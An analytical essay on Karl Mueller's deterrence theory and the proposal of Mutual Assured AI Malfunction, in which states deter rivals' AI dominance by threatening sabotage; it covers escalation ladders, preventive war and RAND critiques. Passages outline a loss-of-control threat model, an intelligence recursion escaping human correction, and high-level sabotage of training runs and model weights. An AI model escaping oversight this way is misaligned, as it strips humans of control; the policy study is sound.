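# Karl P. Mueller on deterrence and the stability of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

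## Karl Mueller and the proposal to deter AI dominance by sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for keeping the peace between states that compete to build the most powerful artificial intelligence. Each state would know that its rivals would sabotage any bid it made for dominance through AI, so none would try. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the idea in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The three took the name and much of the reasoning from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

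On 13 March 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with a long record in nuclear strategy, published *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In it, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that threats of sabotage would make the rivalry stable. Mazarr has since called MAIM probably the most widely discussed proposal for maintaining stability on the way to very advanced AI, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

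Karl P. Mueller, the second of the commentary's three authors, is a political scientist who studied war before turning to AI. Mueller took a doctorate at Princeton, taught at the US Air Force's School of Advanced Air and Space Studies, and joined RAND in 2001. Mueller's books on airpower include *Denying Flight* (2013), on no-fly zones, and *Precision and Purpose* (2015), on the air campaign in the Libyan civil war. *Striking First* (2006), written with four colleagues, is about attacks that states launch to forestall a threat. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), also co-written, is about escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a line the parties regard as significant. Mueller later wrote another RAND report on the subject, *Understanding Escalation*, with Mazarr, Massicot and twelve others. In 2018, Mueller wrote about how NATO might deter a Russian attack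 on the Baltic states.

Mueller's work on AI dates from 2025 and includes a RAND paper published that July, *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does a broad range of important tasks better or more efficiently than people, and Mueller's definition adds the ability to improve itself. Mueller now works with colleagues at RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which has run hundreds of simulations of AI crises for officials and company leaders. Two joint reports followed in 2026. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) studied how AI could change warfare, including the contest between hiding and finding forces. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposed a strategy for the United States during the transition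 to AGI.

### Deterrence, and what an attacker compares

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by making the act look worse than not acting. Mueller (2018), in *Conventional Deterrence Redux*, puts the weight on the comparison. A government that thinks about attacking has two futures in view, one with the attack and one without it, and it chooses the one that looks better. Mueller states this in words. In symbols, deterrence holds when

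*pB* − *C* < *S*

where *p* is the attacker's own estimate of its chance of success, *B* is what success would be worth to it, *C* is the cost it expects to pay, and *S* is the value it puts on holding back. Nobody can fill in the numbers for a real crisis, and Mueller warns that they are rarely quantifiable. But the expression does show where a defender can push.

Deterrence by denial lowers *p*. If NATO kept enough troops in Estonia to stop a Russian invasion near the border, Russian leaders would see little chance of success and so little reason to attack. Deterrence by punishment raises *C*. During the Cold War, Switzerland and Yugoslavia could not count on defeating a much stronger invader, so they prepared to inflict heavy losses of lives and equipment during an invasion and occupation. Punishment can also include strikes on the attacker's homeland. Reassurance raises *S* by making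 the situation without an attack more acceptable, for example through a trade agreement that brings a rival income every year the peace lasts.

*S* is easy to overlook because most discussion of deterrence concerns threats. Mueller's example is Japan in 1941. Japanese leaders could not bear to call off their war in China, so a future without a wider war looked intolerable to them and their *S* was very low. Their *p* was much too high because they had convinced themselves that a series of lightning attacks would push the Americans and British into an armistice. A threat can also lower *S*, because weapons that one state builds to deter an attack may make its rival feel less safe.

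All the terms in the inequality are beliefs. Mueller writes that "deterrence happens in the mind of the potential aggressor", and the true costs of a war matter beforehand only so far as they affect what that aggressor expects. Deterring an enemy is therefore different from destroying its ability to attack, which Mueller calls "brute force", a term from the economist Thomas Schelling, because a deterred state could still attack but decides not to.

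A threat therefore needs credibility, which is how strongly the target believes that the other side will carry it out. A threat to begin a nuclear war over a fishing dispute would have almost none, because carrying it out would be madness. Mueller makes a less extreme point about the interests that the United States most wants to protect from Russia and China. He argues that they are not vital enough to make nuclear threats in their defence very believable, so deterrence has to rely mainly on conventional forces.

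Governments sometimes try to gain credibility by drawing a red line, a threshold that will bring a response if an opponent crosses it, such as "If your troops cross this border, we will fight." In a chapter on AI for the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Mueller notes that an explicit red line can also show an opponent how close it may safely come, whereas a vaguer threat might have kept it further away.

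### Mutual assured destruction

Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have little incentive to start or escalate a war. The standard example is mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can destroy the other with nuclear weapons even after being struck first.

MAD depends on a secure second strike. If one nuclear power launches a surprise attack and destroys nine out of ten of its rival's weapons, the remaining tenth can still devastate the attacker's cities, so the attack gains it nothing worthwhile. States keep some of their weapons safe by putting missiles on submarines, which are hard to find, and on trucks that move around. In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon adds decoys and randomised movements, and observes that even a near-perfect missile shield would leave other ways to attack, such as a bomb smuggled into the country before the war.

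MAD deters by threatening punishment, but the threat may not seem credible at first, because a government that has already suffered a nuclear attack might see no point in retaliating. Mueller argues in the 2025 chapter that nuclear weapons are destructive enough to make up for this doubt, since even a small chance of losing a whole society is enough to deter.

A defence that stopped every missile would protect the state that built it, but it would also take away the rival's power to retaliate, and with it the rival's security. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which in effect kept each exposed to attack by the other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang draw on this episode for their proposal.

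### Why a bid for AI dominance would threaten rivals

Hendrycks and colleagues begin their argument with superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, which they describe as a way to speed up all later military invention. They suggest that a state that alone possessed it might have the kind of advantage over its rivals that the Conquistadors had over the Aztecs. The advantage would also be economic, because AI agents that do skilled work turn capital into labour, so a country with more AI chips could outproduce one with more people.

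They distinguish two degrees of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed in place, for instance with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would undo nuclear deterrence itself. AI might reveal where submarines are, pinpoint mobile launchers, or run a missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. Any state that relied on a secure second strike would then have lost it, and its fate would depend on what the state with the AI chose to do.

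This assumes that the leading state keeps control of the AI it builds, and it might not. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. If that made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would fit into a year, and the people in charge might no longer be able to follow or correct it. A government rushing to beat its rivals could start such a process and lose control of it. The resulting AI would endanger every country, including those that had no part in the race.

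A rival is therefore in danger if the racing state loses control, and also if it keeps control, because the racing state itself is then the threat. This gives the rival a reason to stop the work, and it has to do so before the project succeeds because it may lack the means afterwards. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate this as the core of the case, arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable geopolitical advantage.

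Hendrycks and colleagues cite the early nuclear age as evidence that governments and their advisers think this way. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, to be made before it became more dangerous. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

### How rivals would stop it

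Hendrycks and colleagues' main empirical claim is that a destabilising AI project is relatively easy to sabotage. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips in large buildings that need power and cooling. It also depends on software that hackers can attack and staff whom a foreign service can recruit or blackmail. A state could bury its data centres, but that would add years and great expense, and it would not protect against hackers or insiders.

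The possible actions form an escalation ladder, a sequence of steps from mildest to most severe. The first step is espionage, through which a state learns what its rival is building and where the weak points are. The next is covert sabotage. An insider might tamper with training data or with the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, or hackers might quietly degrade a training run so that the finished system performs worse than its makers expected. If that failed, the state could turn to open cyberattacks, for example on a data centre's cooling or on a power plant that supplies it. The next step is physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think such strikes would probably be unnecessary, but the possibility of them backs up the milder steps. At the top of the ladder, states might threaten targets unrelated to AI.

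In Mueller's terms, most of this ladder is deterrence by denial. The racing state is supposed to conclude that its project will be disabled before it pays off, so the money spent and the risks taken would be wasted. Only the top rung, which threatens other assets, is clearly punishment, the form of deterrence that MAD relies on throughout. If the threat fails and a rival wrecks the data centre, the rival has moved from deterrence to brute force.

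Hendrycks and colleagues think the danger and the means of sabotage already exist, so states need only recognise their position and would not have to create MAIM by treaty. The abstract of *Superintelligence Strategy* describes MAIM as the situation in which AI superpowers "already" find themselves. The executive summary is a little more cautious and describes them as approaching it. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a shorter version of the argument in TIME, predicts that MAIM "will become the default regime" as nations recognise the possibility.

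### Keeping the standoff steady

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the standoff could go wrong, calling it only "potentially stable". They argue that rivals have to maintain deterrence deliberately, citing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a precedent, and recommend several measures for doing so.

Under the proposal, states should make their escalation ladders clear to one another, so that a government knows what conduct will bring sabotage and can tell a limited attack on an AI project from the start of a general war. They should build large data centres far from cities, where a strike would kill few people and so be less likely to set off a wider conflict. They should also prepare cyberattacks on AI facilities in advance, so that leaders have an option short of missiles.

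Transparency is meant to keep states from attacking the wrong target or attacking out of fear. Most AI work is not a bid for dominance, but a rival may be unable to tell a commercial data centre from a secret recursion project. Inspections and other forms of verification would let states check without relying on spies alone. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this part to be hard. They class the preparation of cyberattacks as a "tame" technical problem, one with clear limits and a clear test of success. Their "wicked" problems, where each attempted solution can create new difficulties, include setting thresholds, signalling intent, watching rival projects and keeping verification up to date as AI changes.

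The standoff need not be permanent. It would allow time for research that might make an intelligence recursion safer and more predictable. States could then agree to proceed slowly, under multilateral supervision, with little tolerance for risk and a negotiated division of the benefits.

Deterrence restrains only governments that have something to lose, so Hendrycks and colleagues add nonproliferation to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists. This means tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into AI services. The last part of the strategy is competitiveness. States would use AI to strengthen their armed forces and economies, and would make chips at home to avoid depending on Taiwan.

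## Mueller's work on preventive attack, coercion and escalation

Under MAIM, a state would damage a rival's AI project before the project had harmed anyone. Mueller studied this kind of attack long before anyone proposed it for AI. In 2002 the Bush administration announced that the United States might strike terrorists and hostile states before they attacked, and the US Air Force then sponsored a study of when such attacks make sense. Mueller wrote the resulting book, RAND's *Striking First* (2006), with Jasen Castillo, Forrest Morgan, Negeen Pegahi and Brian Rosen.

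### When striking first pays

A preemptive attack is aimed at an enemy that seems about to attack. The attacker expects a fight within days or weeks and wants to strike first. A preventive attack is aimed at a more distant threat, usually a rival that is gaining strength, and the attacker would rather fight now than later. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is the standard example of preemption. Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear reactor in Iraq was preventive, and so was the 2003 invasion of Iraq, although the US government called it preemption.

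Preemptive wars are very rare. Mueller and colleagues cite a count by the political scientist Dan Reiter, who found three since 1815: the First World War, China's attack on United Nations forces in Korea, and the 1967 war. Preventive wars are more common. Most analysts agree that great powers have started eight against one another since 1792.

Mueller and colleagues use "anticipatory attack" for both preemptive and preventive attack, because a government considering either has to estimate how likely the rival is to attack if left alone and how much better it would be to strike first than to be struck first. The second estimate includes political consequences, such as losing allies, as well as military results.

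Their reasoning is verbal, but it fits the inequality for deterrence, in which a government compares attacking with holding back. Holding back now has two possible outcomes. Let *q* be the chance that the rival attacks later, *W* the value of suffering that attack, *N* the value of continued peace, and *A* the value of striking now. Striking looks better when

*A* > *qW* + (1 − *q*)*N*, or equivalently *q* > (*N* − *A*) / (*N* − *W*)

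Suppose, for illustration, that peace is worth 0, striking now −30 and suffering an attack −100. The government should then strike only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 30 per cent. If the later attack would be ten times worse, at −1,000, the threshold drops to 3 per cent. So a government that expects its rival to acquire a decisive weapon may decide to attack on fairly weak evidence that the rival means harm.

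The chance *q* is also hard to estimate. Better spying can reveal what an enemy has already decided, which helps most when an attack is close. It helps less with a distant threat, because a state that does not yet have a weapon may not have decided whether to use it, or against whom.

### What governments did

In several of the book's twelve case studies, all from after 1945, leaders seriously considered striking first but decided against it. Israel held back in October 1973 because its leaders judged that the political damage from preempting Egypt would outweigh the military gain. In the Cuban missile crisis, American leaders thought war would be so much worse than the status quo that even a slight chance of avoiding it was reason to try.

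The United States considered preventive attacks on the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1955, and on China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964. It chose deterrence both times. In the Soviet case, moral revulsion at striking first was a leading reason, and many opponents of a preventive war spoke more about that than about how many people it might kill. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Chinese case as a precedent for MAIM, although the United States ultimately accepted China's programme.

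Osirak is a closer precedent, since Israel did destroy the reactor. But Iraq learned from the raid and made its later weapons programmes much harder to attack. Mueller and colleagues conclude that a limited strike can delay a determined state, but that removing the nuclear threat permanently generally requires replacing its government.

A smaller case resembles the covert steps on MAIM's escalation ladder. In 1990 assassins killed Gerald Bull, an engineer who was building Iraq a "supergun" able to hit Israel. Mueller and colleagues note that the attacker's identity may not be obvious in small attacks like this, which makes a wider war less likely. They also point out that their cases leave out covert attacks that stayed secret, so the historical record may understate how often covert sabotage happens and works.

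Mueller and his co-authors concluded that anticipatory attack was a "niche contingency" for American policy, and that the armed forces should be able to carry one out but should not be designed around it. Such an attack depends heavily on intelligence about intentions, which are harder to observe than tanks or factories. It can also have opposite effects on different countries. After the invasion of Iraq, Iran was less inclined than Libya to give up its nuclear programme. They generally expected intimidation to work best on weak states, while stronger ones would build weapons in ways that were harder to attack, which matters for MAIM because it is meant for the strongest states.

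They also warned that American preventive attacks would weaken the norm that discourages other countries from launching their own. A government that believed an American attack was inevitable might strike first, and threats of retaliation would do little to stop it because it would already expect to lose nearly everything.

### MAIM as preventive attack

Sabotaging an AI project because of what its owner could do later is preventive. Hendrycks and colleagues correctly call this "preventive sabotage". In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, however, both James Fearon and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage loosely refer to attacking AI projects as preemption.

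The confusion is understandable because a preventive attack can be urgent. Israel regarded an Iraqi bomb as a long-term danger but believed that it had to hit Osirak at once or lose the chance. An intelligence recursion might similarly leave a rival with a few weeks to stop the project, even though the threat would mature later and no attack was imminent.

Some motives for sabotage do not fit Mueller and colleagues' definition of prevention, which includes only attacks meant to avoid being attacked later and excludes those meant merely to slow a state's relative decline. The definition would cover a government that sabotaged a rival's training run because it feared conquest, but not one that feared falling behind economically. On a strict reading, it would also exclude a government that feared the rival would lose control of its AI, since the rival in that case has no plan to attack anyone.

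International law permits force only in self-defence or with the approval of the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each have a veto. Acting in self-defence before an attack has traditionally required near-certain knowledge that the attack is imminent, which a training run does not provide. Some legal scholars have proposed allowing a state to act when it is about to lose its last chance to stop a threat, a standard that would suit MAIM well. When *Striking First* appeared, this proposal had not won wide acceptance, and most scholars also rejected the idea that a graver threat justifies acting on weaker evidence. The legal problem is most serious for missile strikes on data centres. It is harder to say whether corrupting a file counts as force at all.

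An illegal attack can still seem legitimate if enough people think its purpose was moral, and their opinions may change. But a saboteur who cannot claim self-defence should expect to lose more allies and trade than one who can.

Brundage describes a way to reduce that disadvantage. States could first agree on safety and security standards for AI, verify compliance, and threaten force only against a clear violation. The attacker could then cite a rule that others recognised. The published escalation ladders that Hendrycks and colleagues want would reduce the disadvantage only partly, because the other government would not have agreed to the rule and might see the ladder as a rival's list of threats.

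### Coercion and escalation

Coercion means using threats or limited force to change what another party chooses to do. In a 1998 article in *Security Studies*, Mueller discussed denial and punishment as strategies of coercion and what they meant for air power.

*Striking First* treats deterrence as a form of coercion that preserves the status quo. The other form, compellence, makes a target change what it is doing. The two overlap, since making an enemy stop something can also be described as deterring it from continuing. MAIM would need both: deterrence before a project begins, and compellence once it is under way. Compellence is likely to be harder because the threat has to make a government abandon work it has paid for and perhaps publicly promoted.

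If the threat fails and sabotage follows, the conflict could spread. *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, 2008) examines escalation using history from the First World War to Somalia in the early 1990s, and structured exercises with experts that included a possible conflict between China and the United States. The study grew out of a 2004 war game, sponsored by the Air Force's director of strategic planning, in which escalation ran out of control and surprised both the players and the people running the game. Other large war games of the period had similar results.

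For Morgan and colleagues, it is enough that one participant considers the threshold significant, so a state can escalate without realising it. They distinguish three mechanisms:

- Deliberate escalation happens when a state knowingly crosses a threshold, to gain an advantage or to send a message.
- Inadvertent escalation happens when a state means to do what it does but fails to see that its opponent will regard it as crossing a line.
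- Accidental escalation comes from something nobody in charge intended, such as a pilot bombing the wrong building.

All three could follow from one act of sabotage. Suppose engineers in one country find that foreign agents have been corrupting the data for a large training run. Their government is furious and deliberately escalates by shutting down a power plant that supplies the attacking country's data centres, knowing that this goes further than the original attack.

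Suppose instead that the government only wants to find out who did it, so its hackers search the suspected country's military networks. One of those networks also carries warnings of nuclear attack, and the officers who find the intruders think somebody is preparing to disable their warning system. This escalation is inadvertent. Escalation would be accidental if the government approved a small cyberattack on one cooling system and the malicious code spread to a port or a hospital.

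Morgan and colleagues recommend deterrence to prevent deliberate escalation, clearer thresholds to prevent inadvertent escalation, and tighter management of one's own forces to prevent accidental escalation. MAIM's published escalation ladders mainly address inadvertent escalation. They would have done nothing about the malicious code in the example, and a government that was angry enough would escalate even though it knew the thresholds.

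How dangerous the accidents are is open to dispute. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, from MIT's Center for International Studies, points out that very few wars have begun without the approval of political leaders. Incidents can escalate a crisis, but somebody usually has to decide to fight. In the example, the hospital matters most for its effect on the next decision.

### From nuclear programmes to AGI

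Mueller applied this work to AI in July 2025 in *Heeding the Risks*, which sets out a typology of the ways a state might respond in a race for AGI and focuses mostly on preventive action against a rival's programme. It considers both a state that sees its rival about to win, which is the case MAIM addresses, and a state that has already won and faces challenges to its new dominance. Mueller therefore treats the transition as potentially unstable both before and after somebody builds AGI.

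Mueller uses the history of power shifts between states and of nuclear proliferation to identify what would make leaders attack. Leaders who are uncertain about AGI and cannot rule out a catastrophe may feel strong pressure to act before it is too late, but they may also hesitate to take a great risk against a danger of unknown size and timing. In the inequality above, a very low *W* makes striking attractive even when *q* is small, but a government with no firm idea of either value has a poor case for starting a war.

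Kreps takes a stronger view of uncertainty in the collection that bears her name. She thinks the long, uncertain period before AGI is the main source of danger, because states will misjudge one another's progress, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage replies in effect that speed itself is the hazard, since competitors cut corners. Mueller's argument suggests another difficulty for Kreps. Clearer information would calm a rival only if it were reassuring, and proof that the other side was six months from a decisive weapon could alarm the rival instead.

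Other RAND research reaches similar conclusions. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the variables that affect the risk of preventive war over AGI. The newsletter Import AI quotes a RAND finding that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. The newsletter concludes that people who advise governments may give leaders a reason to attack by persuading them that AI will be extremely powerful.

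Mueller does not regard such a war as likely. That same July, he published "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't" with Zachary Burdette, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak. The cases in *Striking First* give some support to this view, at least for preventive war, because leaders have often found reasons to wait.

AI might also cause a war by distorting leaders' judgement. In *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*, Ruberry (September 2026) relayed a CNN report that the US military had prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East in spring 2026 after an AI chatbot misidentified what was on board. A source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war", but no war followed, and that judgement comes from this source alone. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems can speed up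 escalation and overload decision-makers with information during a crisis. Still, a "probably won't" leaves room for near misses, which would be more worrying if they became common.

### Beliefs about AGI and the survival of nuclear deterrence

Mueller's view that deterrence depends on the attacker's beliefs also appears in the work on AI. In *Striking First*, Mueller and colleagues had already written that in decisions to start wars "perceptions are what matter". Their example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders went to war partly because they thought Russia would soon be too strong to beat, but had overestimated how fast Russia was growing.

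In his 2025 chapter, Mueller applies this to AGI. Leaders might attack because they fear a rival is about to gain the power to destroy their nuclear forces, even if no AI could ever provide that power. Frelinger and Mueller likewise attribute the race itself to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI would gain an overwhelming and lasting lead.

Fearon's chapter in the same collection is a good test of the claim, because it argues that the most frightening of these expectations is wrong. Fearon starts from the fact that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. An AGI that made its owner enormously rich would not change this. Fearon compares a conflict between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling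 match, which the stronger side tends to win. A conflict between nuclear powers is closer to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one.

To escape this, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are unlikely even with superintelligence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation or confidently estimate its chance of success. A cyberattack would probably shut down the enemy's communications only temporarily. The threatened state could also adapt. If AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, for example, the United States could move missile submarines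 into Lake Superior and Russia could use Lake Baikal.

The main obstacles Fearon identifies are missing information and the impossibility of a realistic test, so his argument does not depend on AI staying weak. He allows one exception, an AI that could control the minds of the enemy's leaders. He also accepts that AGI could help a state take marginal territory, and that even a modest improvement in first-strike ability could set off an arms race or make each side more afraid of the other in a crisis.

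If Fearon is right, what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "strategic monopoly" is improbable, though the lesser danger they describe, "subnuclear dominance", is still partly plausible. A nuclear-armed state could still resist demands that threatened its existence, but it might have to give in to smaller ones.

Fearon guesses that leaders who believed their chances of a successful first strike had improved would still not attempt one, because the risk would be too great. His argument is about the stronger state's temptation to strike, while Mueller is concerned with the weaker state's fear, and the weaker state has an option that would do it much less harm than nuclear war. In the earlier example, if the loss from covert sabotage is 1 instead of 30, the government should act once it puts the chance of a later attack above 1 per cent. Its estimate might easily be higher than that even if Fearon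 could show that its fear was exaggerated.

Real capabilities still influence these beliefs somewhat. A government can hide its launchers, move its submarines and test whether its own forces can find them, and what it learns should affect how frightened it is. Leaders convinced that their deterrent would survive would have much less reason to sabotage a rival out of fear of being conquered. They might still want to stop a rival that seemed about to lose control of its AI, since threatening nuclear retaliation doesn't protect against loss of control.

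## The RAND case against MAIM and the reply to it

In their RAND commentary, Rehman and colleagues review all of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which they describe as a vision for secure and safe competition between the United States and China, but they examine MAIM most closely. They agree with its inventors on some points. Writing about MAIM again in 2026, Mazarr called it "compelling", credited it with starting a necessary debate, and accepted that a great power afraid of subjugation might launch a preventive war. The RAND authors doubt that threats of sabotage would make such a war less likely.

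Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025, both to RAND and to several later critics, some of whom had built on the commentary.

### Carrying out the threat

One RAND objection, as Mazarr restates it, is that the threat is not credible because neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja point again to AI companies' huge data centres and lax security, and add that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

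A recent war has shown how exposed data centres are. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute judged this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that six months later Amazon announced it could not recover data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and that its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. But Iran hit commercial sites in small neighbouring states during an open war, so the strikes are not evidence that China could do the same in Virginia, or would dare to.

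RAND and its critics are also considering different tasks. Wrecking a country's whole AI industry might well take hundreds of strikes, while interrupting one intelligence recursion might take only an attack on the few sites with enough chips to run it. Hendrycks and Khoja have the better argument on the narrower task, at least for a first interruption.

Keeping the project stopped is harder. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a state can rebuild its data centres or move the training elsewhere. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute critique that Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to David Abecassis, adds that developers who find a corrupted training run can go back to the last clean copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could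 have reached. Abecassis also reports, from what he admits is a small sample of tabletop exercises, that the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects without halting either.

A state that is able to sabotage a rival's AI project might also be afraid to do it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that China seemingly cannot launch a long-range missile strike that the United States would know was non-nuclear. Cyberattacks are safer, but the US government declared in 2018 that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging one with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney argue that such threats could deter sabotage.

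Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of American threat in support of MAIM. They take the fact that no rival has brought down the US power grid as a sign that a vague threat can work. But this threat discourages cyberattacks on infrastructure, and MAIM's escalation ladder includes cyberattacks on the power plants that supply data centres.

That leaves covert sabotage as the most believable threat, but also the least likely to stop a determined state for long. Mueller similarly observes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that attacks subtle enough to conceal may achieve less.

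### Whether the threat would deter

Rehman and colleagues argue that even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a state, because the state would lose its AI programme either way, and so would lose about as much by halting it as by having it sabotaged.

Some invented numbers show the problem. Let success be worth 100 to the racing state, and let stopping and being sabotaged both be worth 0. If sabotage succeeds 90 per cent of the time, racing is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the state should race. To deter it, the rival must add a penalty *P* that accompanies successful sabotage and is large enough that

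0.1 × 100 − 0.9*P* < 0

which means that *P* must be above about 11. A great deal depends on how reliable the sabotage is. If it works 99 per cent of the time, a penalty of just over 1 is enough. If it works half the time, the penalty has to exceed 100, which is as much as the prize.

If Abecassis is right that sabotage usually only delays a project, MAIM would have to rely on the top of its escalation ladder, where states threaten things other than AI. Abecassis considers this a far more dangerous kind of deterrence.

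The example leaves out what the state must still spend on the project. If that comes to more than 10, racing is no longer worthwhile even without a penalty. In a footnote about protecting AI sites, Mueller makes the general point that deterrence by denial works only if the attempt is costly, because someone with little to lose will try even when success is very unlikely. Frontier AI costs billions of dollars, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's argument. But a country would buy many of the same chips for ordinary commercial use, so the extra cost of a bid for dominance could be fairly small.

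Hendrycks and Khoja mainly reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping anyone. Rivals would increase the pressure in steps and reserve the most severe sabotage for the most dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion. The racing state would then have a reason to choose safer methods, and it would have to divert money from research to protection. If it protected everything and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have ample proof of its hostile intentions.

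The argument about safer methods holds up well in a numerical example. Suppose the state could run a slower project, with people still directing the research, that would be worth 40 if left alone. If rivals sabotaged such projects 10 per cent of the time, it would be worth 36, against 10 for the recursion, so the state would choose the slower project even without an added penalty. RAND's objection depends on the state having to choose between racing and stopping, and is much weaker once there is a third option. But rivals have to be able to tell the two kinds of project apart and leave the slower one alone. The argument about hostile intentions is weaker, because a state that was only frightened would protect its data centres too.

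Mueller remarks in the 2025 chapter, however, that a state losing the race might be quite willing to trade its rook for an opponent's queen. It would lose its own AI programme in retaliation but come out ahead by wrecking the leader's stronger one. This makes MAIM's threat more believable, because the state that is behind has a good reason to carry it out. It also means the leader cannot deter the attack by threatening to respond in kind and would have to threaten something worse. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that Russia, whose AI industry is weak, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

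### Knowing when to strike

Rehman and colleagues also saw no obvious point at which a state should attack, and doubted that intelligence on a rival's progress could be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" is too vague to serve as a red line and propose the intelligence recursion instead. They write that most projections put superintelligence months to years after a recursion starts, which would leave rivals time to act. They also deny that a red line has to be precise. Governments could clarify it in talks, and if talks failed, an early act of sabotage would show that the other side had crossed it. Delaney gives an example of useful vagueness. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but the possibility still restrains Russia.

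MAIM works only if AI takeoff happens at a moderate pace. Delaney observes that China might not notice a very fast takeoff in time, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead.

It also needs the recursion to have a recognisable beginning, but AI is taking over research gradually. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing" problem, in which a state advances by steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Abecassis adds that a recursion is about the last moment when anyone could react, so an error in the estimate of months to years would be very damaging.

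In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published unusually direct evidence of how fast one company's AI research is accelerating, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up.

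Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Mueller's timeline was much longer; in September 2025, he did not expect AGI before the 2030s.

These findings support RAND's objection. Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but people still took part in the research, so this was not yet a recursion. A rival waiting for the recursion would not have acted during this speedup, and one determined to act earlier would have had no clear moment to do so.

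Even inspectors inside Anthropic found it hard to judge whether its models had crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Foreign spies with less access would probably find such a threshold even harder to judge.

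METR also reported that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other developers. Rival states would face the same difficulty with transparency, because the details that would let China judge how close an American company was to a recursion might also help Chinese companies catch up.

Still, METR's work gives Hendrycks and Khoja some encouragement. A small team with good access roughly measured the pace of progress and published its conclusion. Inspectors might therefore be able to support an agreement about how fast AI research should go, even if they could not identify exactly when it became dangerous.

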